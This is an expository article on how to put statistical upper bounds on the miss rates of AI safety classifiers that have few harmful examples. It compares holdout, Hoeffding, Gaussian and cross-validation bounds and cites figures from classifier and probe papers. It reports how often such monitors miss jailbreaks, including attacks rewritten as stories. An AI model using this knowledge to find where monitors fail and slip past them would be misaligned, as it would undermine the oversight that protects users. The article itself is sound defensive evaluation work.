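# Holdout and VC-style bounds on the error of safety classifiers trained on few harmful examples

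## What is being estimated, and from how few examples

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or benign. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these classifiers beside the main model to catch misuse, such as requests for help with malware, and jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that check each interaction and block the reply when a request looks dangerous.

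Every safety classifier misses some harmful inputs, and its developer often has only a few dozen harmful examples with which to estimate what share it misses. Two statistical methods can put an upper bound on that share. The developer can keep some harmful examples out of training and count how many of them the finished classifier misses. Or the developer can train on all the examples and add a penalty for the model's flexibility to its error rate on the training examples. The second method is called VC after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and goes back to their work around 1970.

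### Scores, thresholds and kinds of classifier

Most safety classifiers compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score reaches a threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current example, an open-weight classifier of the same name from the company Reflection. It returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and by default flags an item when any score is at least 0.5. With a higher threshold, a classifier wrongly flags fewer benign inputs but misses more harmful ones. Anthropic moved the boundary the other way for Fable 5. It widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and accepted wrongly blocking more users in order to miss fewer attacks.

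The models that produce the scores use labelled examples in quite different ways, which affects the choice of bound.

A prompted language model needs no training examples. The developer writes a policy into the prompt and asks a general model for a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends its models for classifying content against a policy that the developer supplies. Such a model may return only a yes or a no, which leaves no threshold to adjust.

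A fine-tuned model starts as a language model and then learns the classification task from labelled data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's early classifiers this way. A language model wrote much of their harmful training data to match a list of forbidden topics.

The third kind, a probe, is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing a prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest multiplies each activation vector by one learned weight vector and averages the results over the prompt. Deployed systems combine these kinds of classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a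 probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned model for a second check.

### Two error rates

A classifier's miss rate is the probability that it passes a harmful input, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a benign one. The miss rate is commonly called the false negative rate. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses "pass guardrail rate" for the share of jailbreak attempts that a defence lets through.

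Both definitions depend on what counts as "truly" harmful, which a policy must settle before anyone can count misses. In its guide to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The company intends to block the first two categories, so a professional penetration tester's blocked request counts as a correct catch under this policy but would count as a false alarm under a looser one.

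Each rate also depends on the population of inputs. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted language model, on several sets of benign and harmful prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. It missed 8.58% of short, plainly worded attacks and 20.65% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Anthropic states that a new Fable 5 classifier blocks a reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is a miss rate below 1% for that technique, but it does not establish the rate for other techniques.

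A miss rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a classifier that flags everything misses nothing. Ovalle and colleagues therefore compared models after setting each one's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris Content Guard then missed 21.4% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed 53.4%, although the two had nearly the same F1 score at their default settings. F1 is a common summary score that combines missed violations and false alarms.

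A company can learn only a limited amount about its classifier's errors from its own traffic figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production queries over a month. This rate includes both correct catches and false alarms. If nearly all traffic is benign, the false alarm rate cannot be much above 0.05%, but the miss rate could be anything. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), on a defence system for AI agents, makes the general point that block rates are not estimates of either error rate, and that estimating those rates requires examples with known labels.

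### Estimates and bounds

Suppose a classifier misses 3 of 60 harmful examples that were not used to build it. The natural point estimate of its miss rate is 5%. This may be very close to the truth, but the estimate alone gives no indication of how far off it could be. A classifier with a true miss rate of 10% would miss three or fewer in about one in seven such samples.

An error bound is a number computed from the data by a rule that allows for this kind of luck. The rule must give a number at least as large as the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the chance of failure the developer will accept. With δ = 0.05, if many developers drew fresh data and applied the same rule, at most one in twenty would get a bound below the true rate. The probability comes from the random draw of the data. The true rate is fixed, so once a developer has computed a bound of,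 say, 12%, the true rate is either above 12% or not.

*BACGUARD* (2026), which presents a system that blocks unauthorised actions in web applications, reports both a point estimate and an upper bound for the false alarm rate. The system blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, so the point estimate is zero. The true rate is probably not exactly zero, and the paper gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22%. The requests came from a traffic generator, so the bound applies only to similar traffic.

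If two bounds are both valid at the same δ, the smaller one is tighter. Tightness is the only useful basis for comparing them, because a bound can be valid without being informative. For example, a bound of 100% is always valid, since no error rate can exceed it. Bounds of 100% or more are called vacuous. A tight bound is also different from an accurate estimate, and a method can be good at producing one but no help with the other.

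### Sixty harmful examples

The developer who will serve as the example throughout has 60 harmful and 100,000 benign labelled examples, and sets δ = 0.05.

Sixty may seem an odd number when companies handle millions of conversations a day. Real attacks of a specific kind are rare in those conversations, though, and someone has to find and label them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an idea of the proportions. Anthropic had a model search about 133 million exchanges with contractors for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. (The search itself used a classifier with some unknown miss rate, and contractors are not the public, so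 one cannot turn these counts into a rate of misuse.)

Some research data sets also contain few harmful examples. Kramár and colleagues had 1,928 short attack prompts to train on but only 41 multi-turn attacks. *SCARCE* (2026), on estimating rare failures, notes that JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, holds about 200 distinct harmful behaviours. *SCARCE* expands its own collection to around 2,000 by adding variants, but still describes it as too limited to represent the variety of real users.

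The 100,000 benign examples do little to make up for the shortage of harmful ones. For a fixed classifier, with the labels taken as given, the 60 harmful examples are a sample from the population of harmful inputs, and the classifier misses each with a probability equal to its miss rate. The benign examples are a separate sample from a separate population, and the classifier flags each with a probability equal to its false alarm rate. Any miss rate can occur with any false alarm rate, so even ten million benign examples would add no direct evidence about misses, however precisely they let the developer estimate the false alarm rate.

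The miss rate is estimated much more coarsely than the false alarm rate. One more miss among 60 harmful examples raises the estimated miss rate by 1.7 percentage points, while one more false alarm among 100,000 benign examples raises the estimated false alarm rate by 0.001 points.

Benign examples help indirectly. The classifier learns from them what harmless traffic looks like, and developers can use them to set the threshold. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Setting the threshold on benign data alone leaves more harmful examples for training or measurement.

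### Why pooled error misleads

The standard theory of classification mostly concerns a single quantity, the probability that the classifier is wrong about an input drawn from the whole population. This is the pooled error. Write p for the prevalence, the share of inputs in that population that are harmful. Then

pooled error = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

If the developer's data are a fair sample of the whole population, p is about 60 in 100,060, or 0.06%. A classifier that flags nothing misses every attack but raises no false alarms, so its pooled error is also 0.06%.

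A useful classifier might catch 54 of the 60 harmful examples and wrongly flag 100 of the 100,000 benign ones. It makes 106 mistakes, a pooled error of 0.106%, while the empty classifier, which flags nothing, makes 60. A training procedure that minimises pooled error will therefore select the empty classifier. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2024), in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification*, identify this as the basic defect of ordinary error minimisation when one class is rare, because misses make up so little of the total error that minimising the total need not reduce them.

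*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports on two text-only classifiers that flagged nothing when requests arrived as images. Each blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 benign ones, because the content of the images never reached them. If one input in 1,667 were an attack, a classifier that flagged nothing would still be about 99.94% accurate.

The problem persists in a milder form even when developers choose the weights deliberately. Kramár and colleagues ranked their classifiers by a weighted average of the errors from all their test sets that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. One simple probe had a combined error of 6.18% even though it missed 99.13% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. Readers can see this only because the paper lists every error rate separately.

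The choice of test set also distorts pooled error. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, far more than a company is likely to meet in practice. The classifier that flags nothing has a pooled error of 50% on a test set that is half attacks and 0.06% in deployment at our prevalence, but its miss rate is 100% in both. As Abbasi and colleagues point out, a change in prevalence alone doesn't alter the distribution of scores within each class, so the miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same. The share of alerts that are genuine does change, and at a 2% attack rate one of their detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one.

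Since p × miss rate can never exceed the pooled error, dividing a bound on the pooled error by p (assuming p is known) gives a bound on the miss rate. At a prevalence of 0.06%, this multiplies the bound by about 1,667. A pooled bound of 0.1% therefore becomes a miss-rate bound of 167%, which is uninformative because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%. To show that the classifier misses at most 10% of attacks, the developer would need a pooled bound of 0.006%, or six mistakes of either type per 100,000 inputs.

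More data cannot make this method work for the useful classifier above. If its true pooled error is 0.106%, then even measuring that error perfectly and dividing it by p gives an upper bound of 177% on the miss rate. The false alarms alone are enough to make the bound uninformative. A useful bound on misses has to come from the 60 harmful examples, treated as a separate sample.

### Two ways to spend the examples

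The first option is a holdout set, which consists of labelled examples that the developer withholds from training and from every choice about the classifier, including its threshold. The developer can then use the binomial distribution to calculate a bound on the miss rate from the number of misses on the withheld harmful examples, regardless of how the classifier works internally. However, withholding 30 of the 60 harmful examples halves the harmful training data, and each miss among those 30 changes the estimated miss rate by 3.3 percentage points.

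How much this matters depends on the kind of classifier. Researchers can test a prompted language model on all 60 examples if none were used to train it or write its prompt, provided they don't revise the prompt in response to its errors and still quote the old result. Trained classifiers do lose training examples to testing, so researchers try to use fewer splits. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, designed a detector that compares a prompt with typical harmful and benign examples, partly to avoid the separate labelled split that their baseline needs for training a final classifier.

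The second option is to train on all 60 examples and use a capacity bound. The miss rate on the training examples tends to understate the true miss rate, because the training procedure chose the classifier for doing well on them. A model flexible enough to memorise 60 prompts can catch all of them and still miss new attacks. A capacity bound corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the richness of the model class, the set of all classifiers the training procedure could have returned. VC dimension is the classic measure of that richness. This option uses every example for training, but the penalty makes the bound looser.

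Both options assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Independent means that drawing one example does not change the probabilities for the next, so sixty rewordings of one jailbreak would not qualify. Identically distributed means that all the examples come from one population. For the bound to apply in deployment, the attacks the classifier meets there must also come from that population, and attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones. A bound on misses computed from the harmful examples alone requires only those examples to be i.i.d., so the benign ones may come from anywhere.

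## The bound from a withheld test set

Suppose the developer sets aside 30 of the 60 harmful examples, trains the classifier on the other 30 together with benign data, fixes the threshold, and only then runs the classifier on the withheld examples. Machine-learning papers call the harmful examples positives and the benign ones negatives. The developer needs only the number of withheld positives the classifier misses to compute an upper bound on its miss rate. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the calculation in 1934, and Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) restated it for classifiers as the test set bound.

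### Inverting the binomial

For a fixed classifier, each withheld positive is like one toss of a biased coin, which lands on "miss" with probability q, the true miss rate. Independent examples make for independent tosses. If the developer withholds m positives, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of k or fewer misses is

B(k, m, q) = the sum, for j from 0 to k, of (m choose j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(m − j).

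For given m and k, the probability of k or fewer misses falls as q rises, because a worse classifier is less likely to produce so few. A developer who has counted k misses can therefore discard every value of q for which this probability is below δ. The largest remaining value is the upper bound. Langford calls this step binomial tail inversion.

To prove that the bound works, let q be the true miss rate. The bound ends up below q only if the developer discarded q, which happens only for counts k with B(k, m, q) < δ. If k* is the largest such count, the bound fails exactly when the classifier misses k* or fewer examples. This has probability B(k*, m, q), which is below δ. The proof uses no approximations, so the guarantee holds for 12 examples as well as for 12,000.

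With no misses the sum has a single term, (1 − q)^m. Setting it equal to δ and solving for q gives the bound

1 − δ^(1/m).

For 30 withheld positives, no misses and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.5%. A classifier that misses 9.5% of attacks would catch all 30 with a probability of 5%, and a worse classifier would do so less often. One miss in 30 raises the bound to 14.9%. When there are misses, the bound has no equally simple formula, but it is quick to compute numerically. The table gives the bound at 95% confidence for several ways of splitting the 60 positives.

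| Positives withheld | Left for training | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 22.1% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| 20 | 40 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 30 | 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.2% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |

The row for 60 is for a prompted language model, which needs no training positives. All these bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% error probability is for putting the miss rate too low. Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval instead, with 2.5% on each side, and its upper end for no misses in 30 is 11.6%. Either is legitimate, but comparing two published bounds requires knowing which kind each one is.

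Because misses come in whole numbers, the bound's true chance of failure is usually somewhat below δ. With 30 positives the bound can never be lower than 9.5%, so it cannot fail for a classifier whose true miss rate is 5%. For a classifier with a true miss rate of 12%, it fails only when there are no misses, which happens about 2% of the time. At a true miss rate just above 9.5%, the chance of failure reaches 5%. This is why nobody can lower the bound uniformly and keep the guarantee, and Langford describes it as "essentially, perfectly tight".

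### Looser formulas

Many textbooks and papers replace the exact calculation with simpler formulas. These are valid, but some give much looser bounds than a small sample can support.

The closest approximation rests on Chernoff's inequality, which caps the binomial probability. When k/m is below q,

B(k, m, q) ≤ exp(−m × KL(k/m ‖ q)), where KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two coin biases are. Because this quantity is never smaller than the exact probability, using it in place of that probability rules out no additional values of q, so the resulting bound can only stay the same or rise. The developer keeps every q for which KL(k/m ‖ q) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. With no misses, KL(0 ‖ q) equals −ln(1 − q), and the bound is still 9.5%. With one miss in 30, the Chernoff bound is 17.7%, compared with the exact 14.9%.

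Hoeffding's form is the one people remember, because it needs only a square root. Since KL(a ‖ b) is never less than 2(a − b)², the true miss rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

For 30 positives, the square root is 22.3 percentage points regardless of the number of misses, so the bound is 22.3% with no misses and 25.7% with one. A binomial count varies much less when the underlying rate is near zero than when it is near a half, but Hoeffding's margin does not adjust for this. The square-root formula therefore differs greatly from the exact calculation at the low miss rates a safety classifier should have. The difference is modest in Langford's own example of 38 errors in 100 tests, where the square-root formula gives a 90% interval of 26% to 50% and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%.

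The choice between the Hoeffding and exact forms of the holdout bound affects how it compares with capacity bounds. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021), a doctoral thesis on capacity bounds, uses Hoeffding's form, which is convenient for theory. For 30 positives with no misses, a capacity bound of 20% would be lower than the Hoeffding bound but still about twice the exact one.

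When there are no misses, ln(1/δ)/m is a good approximation to the bound for mental arithmetic. At 95% confidence it is almost exactly 3/m, which gives 10% for 30 positives.

### Why the Gaussian interval fails near zero

Most published error bars come from the normal approximation rather than the Chernoff or Hoeffding bounds. For an observed miss rate e on m examples, they extend about two standard errors above and below e, where the standard error is √(e(1 − e)/m). The central limit theorem justifies this for any fixed true rate as m grows without limit, but it guarantees little for 30 examples and a rate near zero.

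With no misses in 30 attacks, e and its standard error are both zero, so the Gaussian interval runs from 0% to 0%. With one miss, the interval runs from about −3% to 10%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 8.7%, which is lower than the exact bound for no misses. A classifier that truly misses 5% of attacks will catch all 30 in about 21% of samples. The Gaussian upper bound is zero in each of those samples, so it falls below the true miss rate about 21% of the time, when a 95% bound should do so at most 5% of the time.

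Langford compared the exact interval with the Gaussian "two sigma" interval on standard problems from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data sets. He trained a decision tree on part of each data set and tested it on the rest. He set the upper and lower exact bounds to each fail 2.5% of the time. Some of the two sigma intervals extended below zero or above one, and where the tree made no errors on the test set, the two sigma interval had no width.

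Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with more learning algorithms on 16 data sets. One classifier made no errors on 107 glass samples, which gave a binomial upper limit of a little over 3%. Several made no errors on 4,062 mushrooms, which gave a limit of 0.09%. The Gaussian interval was 0% to 0% in both cases, despite the difference in sample size.

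Researchers still use the Gaussian interval when they evaluate language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Gaussian interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Their simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which favours the Gaussian method because many fell in the middle, where it works best. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran simulations closer to our case, with recall (one minus the miss rate) fixed at values up to 95%. At high recall and with fewer than 50 examples, the Gaussian interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and for some sample sizes 60% or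 less. The Clopper–Pearson interval's coverage never fell below 95%.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what should replace it. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. They recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or Wilson's interval, a 1927 approximation that works much better near zero. Anglin accepts Clopper–Pearson and Wilson but prefers a simplified version of Wilson's. For a general benchmark, the choice hardly matters, and narrower error bars are nice to have.

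The exact method seems the better choice for a safety bound, because the concern is a test set that happens to make the classifier look safer than it is. With no misses in 30 attacks, the exact one-sided 95% bound on the miss rate is 9.5%, compared with 9.2% for the Bayesian bound and 8.3% for the Wilson bound. But a classifier with a true miss rate just above 8.3% catches all 30 attacks about 7.5% of the time, so the Wilson bound can fail more often than the advertised 5%, which is too much added risk for a bound 1.2 percentage points lower.

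### How many positives a target takes

By the zero-miss formula, a developer needs ln δ / ln(1 − target) positives, rounded up, to certify a target miss rate, assuming that the classifier catches every one. At 95% confidence, a target of 10% takes 29 positives, 5% takes 59, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995.

Our developer can therefore certify a miss rate of at most 10% with half of the positives, and at most 5% with nearly all of them. Certifying 1% is impossible with 60 examples, because even a perfect classifier would get a bound no lower than 4.9%. That is too few examples to distinguish it from a classifier that misses one attack in 25.

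These numbers are minimums, and a good classifier will often fail a test of that size. One with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching 59 attacks in a row. Allowing for one miss while still certifying a miss rate of at most 5% raises the requirement from 59 attacks to 93. The developer also has to set the size of the test set beforehand, because adding examples after an unlucky miss until the bound looks acceptable breaks the guarantee.

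Hoeffding's formula gives much worse figures. It requires 600 positives without a miss to certify a miss rate of at most 5%, and almost 15,000 to certify 1%.

Anglin chooses the number of test examples by how precise the recall estimate must be. For a classifier with 90% recall, the simplified Wilson method requires 145 positives to get a 95% interval that extends no more than five percentage points in either direction. Recall is measured only on positives, so the total number of texts to label depends on how rare positives are. At the prevalence in our example, finding 145 attacks would require labelling about 240,000 randomly drawn inputs, and finding 299 would require about half a million.

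All of these counts assume independent examples, which Langford calls the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. Real collections of attacks often violate it, because one person writes several of them or a program generates variants of a few. Anglin gives a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(b − 1), where b is the number of examples in each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With ρ = 0.1, thirty attacks by ten people who wrote three each count as 25 independent ones. Thirty attacks by three people who wrote ten each count as about 16, and the bound with no misses rises from 9.5% for thirty independent attacks to roughly 17%.

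The correction can be drastic for large generated sets. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, and the guarded system refused over 95% of them. If the attempts were independent, they would be enough to estimate the miss rate to within a percentage point, but they all targeted the same ten questions. With ρ again set to 0.1 for illustration, they would carry about as much information as 98 independent attempts.

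### The benign side

The same mathematics applies to false alarms, for which far more test examples are available. Sharma and colleagues drew 5,000 conversations at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and compared how many the system refused with and without the classifiers. With them, it refused 19 more conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

The conversations were unlabelled and the figure is a net change between two systems, so it is only a proxy for the false alarm rate. Treating the 19 as ordinary false alarms gives an exact upper bound of 0.56%. The Gaussian approximation, which the paper uses for its error bars, gives 0.52%. With 19 events, the two methods differ too little to matter in practice.

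Benign data of this kind also keep arriving. Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor system's refusal rates during its first week on production traffic. No company can collect fresh labelled attacks in the same way.

In the running example, the developer could withhold 5,000 of the 100,000 negatives with little effect on training. If the classifier flagged five of them, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would be 0.21%. By contrast, withholding half of the positives would give an upper bound on the miss rate of 10% at best.

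### The same bound for every model

The derivation does not depend on how the classifier works, so the 9.5% bound holds for a keyword filter, a probe or a fine-tuned model with billions of parameters, as long as it caught the same 30 attacks. Langford notes that his model of learning does not mention the set of classifiers that the final one came from.

He describes the procedure as a game between a learner and a sceptical verifier. The learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples. The verifier then draws the examples, counts the errors and computes the bound. An outside auditor with a private collection of attacks could act as the verifier and bound the miss rate of a company's classifier without seeing its weights or training data.

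The calculation requires a classifier chosen without using the sample, so it fails on the 30 training positives. Nagarajan explains that few samples are misleading for any one classifier fixed in advance, but different classifiers have different misleading samples, and training searches for a classifier that does well on the sample at hand. For a filter that flags only exact copies of the 30 training attacks, the formula would give a bound of 9.5%. On 30 withheld attacks, the same filter would miss all or nearly all, and the bound would be close to 100%.

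Adjusting the threshold, the prompt or the choice of model after looking at the withheld positives causes a milder form of the same problem. Whether data count as a test set depends on how they are used, not on what they are called, as Seldin (2025) notes in a section heading of a machine learning textbook.

Nagarajan also argues that no other bound is tighter than the holdout bound, but that it doesn't explain why a classifier works on new data, only that it worked on some. A theorist may find that unsatisfying, but a developer deciding whether to deploy can accept it. The developer's more practical objection is that the withheld examples could have been used for training.

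### What withholding costs in training

Withholding examples for testing can, in principle, make a classifier much worse. Langford points out that for some natural combinations of learning algorithm and problem, adding the test examples to the training set would reduce the true error from 50%, no better than guessing, to zero. Sharma and colleagues found a smaller effect in practice. When they fine-tuned classifiers on subsets of their training data, the classifiers with more data caught substantially more jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate. Neither result shows how much worse a classifier gets when 30 of 60 positives are withheld from training.

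Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, study a case closer to the developer's situation. They trained several types of probe to recognise spam emails and a language model's dishonest answers, using from one to about 150 positives. They paired the positives with either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They then measured AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative) and recall at a false alarm rate of 1%.

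With one to ten positives, the abundant negatives helped. For the five best probes, AUC rose by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. Recall rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty, so the miss rate fell by the same amounts. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared. The gain in recall shrank to 1.5 points for spam but grew slightly to 4.1 points for honesty.

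The benefit did not carry over reliably to a different kind of data. On spam text messages, the email probes trained with abundant negatives caught 3.1 percentage points less of the spam at one to ten positives and 5.9 points less at 50 to 150. The paper acknowledges that spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, and neither task involves jailbreaks. For our developer, the experiment supports using plenty of the benign examples in training, but it is weak evidence that they make up for the withheld positives.

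For their main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept no validation set, the separate data developers usually use to tune a model's settings. They fixed the settings in advance because they reasoned that someone with only a handful of misaligned outputs could not spare any for tuning. In an appendix, they tuned the probes by cross-validation, but drew the tuning examples from a separate pool and left them out of the count of positives.

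Their evaluation still relied on a large, separate test set, half of it positives. They could build one because spam and benchmark lies are plentiful and the scarcity was simulated. A developer who has only ten positives and trains on all of them can copy the training method but has no comparable test set for the resulting probe. Withholding the ten instead would give a bound of 25.9% at best and leave no positives to train on.

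Sixty positives are enough to split between training and testing, and the table above suggests making the test set fairly large if the aim is a low bound. Withholding 12 leaves 48 for training, but the bound cannot be lower than 22.1%. Withholding 30 gives a bound below 22.1% even if the classifier misses two of them. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% will miss two or fewer of 30 about 81% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 10% about 41% of the time. Training on 48 positives instead of 30 may well produce a better classifier, but 12 test examples are too few to show the improvement.

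Some developers test a classifier trained on 30 positives and then retrain on all 60 before deployment. The retrained classifier will probably be better, but the bound applies only to the one they tested.

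## Cross-validation and choosing among candidates

Cross-validation uses each of the 60 positives for testing in one round and for training in the others, so none has to be reserved for testing alone. This gives a good estimate of the miss rate, but turning the estimate into a bound is much harder, and the bound usually applies to a different classifier from the one the developer wants to deploy.

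### Five folds of twelve

In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data at random into k equal parts, called folds. With five folds, each contains 12 of the 60 positives and a fifth of the benign examples. The developer trains one classifier on folds 2 to 5 and counts its misses on fold 1, then trains another on every fold except fold 2 and counts its misses on fold 2, and so on. After five rounds, the developer has tested every positive on a classifier that was not trained on it. Most developers then train a final classifier on all the data and deploy it.

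Suppose five-fold cross-validation on 60 harmful examples produces no misses. The estimated miss rate is 0, but the binomial upper bound of 4.9% for 0 misses in 60 tests does not apply. That bound requires 60 independent tests of one fixed classifier, whereas cross-validation tests five classifiers on 12 examples each.

*A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* (Kääriäinen and Langford, 2005) derives a rigorous bound by treating each fold as a small holdout set. Each of the five bounds gets a failure probability of δ/5, or 1%, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%. If each fold has 12 positives and no misses, each bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/12), or 31.9%, and so is their average. This is more than three times the 9.5% that the developer could get by withholding 30 positives once. A single miss in one fold raises the average to 34.3%.

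Using more folds leaves more data for training but makes this bound worse. With no misses, the bound is 11.6% for two folds of 30 positives, 58.6% for ten folds of six, and 99.9% for leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests 60 classifiers on one positive each.

The average of the five bounds is a bound on the average of the five classifiers' true miss rates. That average is the miss rate of a randomised classifier that picks one of the five at random for each input. Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, treat this randomised classifier as the output of cross-validation because they can prove results about it without assumptions about the learning algorithm. The classifier trained on all 60 positives is probably better than any of the five, but the bound does not cover it.

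Choosing one of the five classifiers at random for each prompt lets an attacker benefit from retrying. If one of the five misses a certain prompt, an attacker who submits that prompt ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. The developer can prevent this by choosing one classifier and keeping it. The five individual bounds hold simultaneously, so the bound of 31.9% applies to whichever one the developer chooses. However, a developer who had settled on the first classifier before seeing any results could have used the ordinary holdout bound for 12 positives, which is 22.1%, and skipped the other four rounds.

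Blum and colleagues also show that Hoeffding's inequality applies to the k-fold estimate as if it came from a single holdout set the size of one fold. This avoids dividing δ by five, but the square-root formula is loose for 12 examples and gives a bound of 35.3%.

Their other results are more favourable to cross-validation. On average, the k-fold estimate is at least as close to the true error of the randomised classifier as a single fold's estimate is to the true error of its own classifier. It is strictly closer under mild conditions, including that there are more than two folds and that the order of the examples doesn't affect training. The theorem does not quantify the improvement, so it cannot justify a tighter bound.

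### Why the folds cannot be pooled

The learning algorithm determines how much information the 60 tests contain. Langford's blog post *Problem*, which presents cross-validation as an open question, describes two extreme cases. In the first, training produces the same classifier in every round, so all 60 tests are of one classifier and the 4.9% bound would be correct.

The other extreme is an absurd learning rule that ignores its input and predicts 1 if the training set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that any classifier has a true error rate of 50%, and the developer tests the rule by leaving out one example at a time. If the whole data set contains an even number of 1s, leaving out a 1 makes the number odd and the rule predicts 1, while leaving out a 0 keeps the number even and the rule predicts 0, so every prediction is correct. If the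 total is odd, every prediction is wrong. With 60 examples, the rule would therefore get all 60 right on half of all data sets, and the pooled calculation would then give an upper bound of 4.9% when the true error rate is 50%.

Ordinary rules have a milder version of the parity rule's defect. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, study a rule that always predicts the more common label in its training data. When the labels are nearly balanced, a fold with slightly too many 1s leaves slightly too many 0s for training, so the rule predicts 0 and does badly on that fold. This links the errors in different folds. With a fresh test set of n examples, the mean squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For k-fold cross-validation of any algorithm that minimises training error, they prove that the worst-case mean squared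 error over data distributions is at least of order √k/n.

There is also some doubt about which error rate cross-validation estimates. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of models trained on many data sets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the particular model in hand. The average may be what a researcher comparing learning algorithms wants, but a developer with one classifier to deploy wants the error rate of that classifier.

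The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are too narrow because they treat the test results as independent. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 examples and 1,000 features. Intervals designed to exclude the true error 10% of the time excluded it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. Theorists have derived intervals that become correct as the sample grows, but these intervals require a stable learning algorithm, meaning one whose output changes little when a few examples change. Bates and colleagues caution that this may not hold for small samples.

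Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar problem in real data. He computed standard 95% intervals for AUC from five-fold cross-validation on about 1,800 data sets and compared them with AUC on a large separate sample. The intervals contained the separate measurement only 55% of the time. Deliberately wider intervals, based on the spread between folds without dividing by √5, contained it about 87% of the time.

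### Bagging and progressive validation

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 to make classifiers more accurate, also reuses the data but selects the test examples differently from cross-validation. The developer draws a new training set from the old one with replacement. In 60 draws from the 60 positives, some appear more than once and about 22 do not appear at all. The developer trains a classifier on the drawn examples, tests it on the positives left out, and repeats the procedure with new draws.

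Bagged classifiers normally vote on each input, but Kääriäinen and Langford's simplest bagging bound again covers a random choice among them. With ten rounds, each round's bound gets a failure probability of 0.5%, and 22 left-out positives with no misses give a bound of 21.4%. This is lower than the five-fold cross-validation bound because each test set is larger, although each classifier trains on only about 38 different positives. An ordinary holdout set of 22 positives with no misses would give a bound of 12.7% and leave the same number for training.

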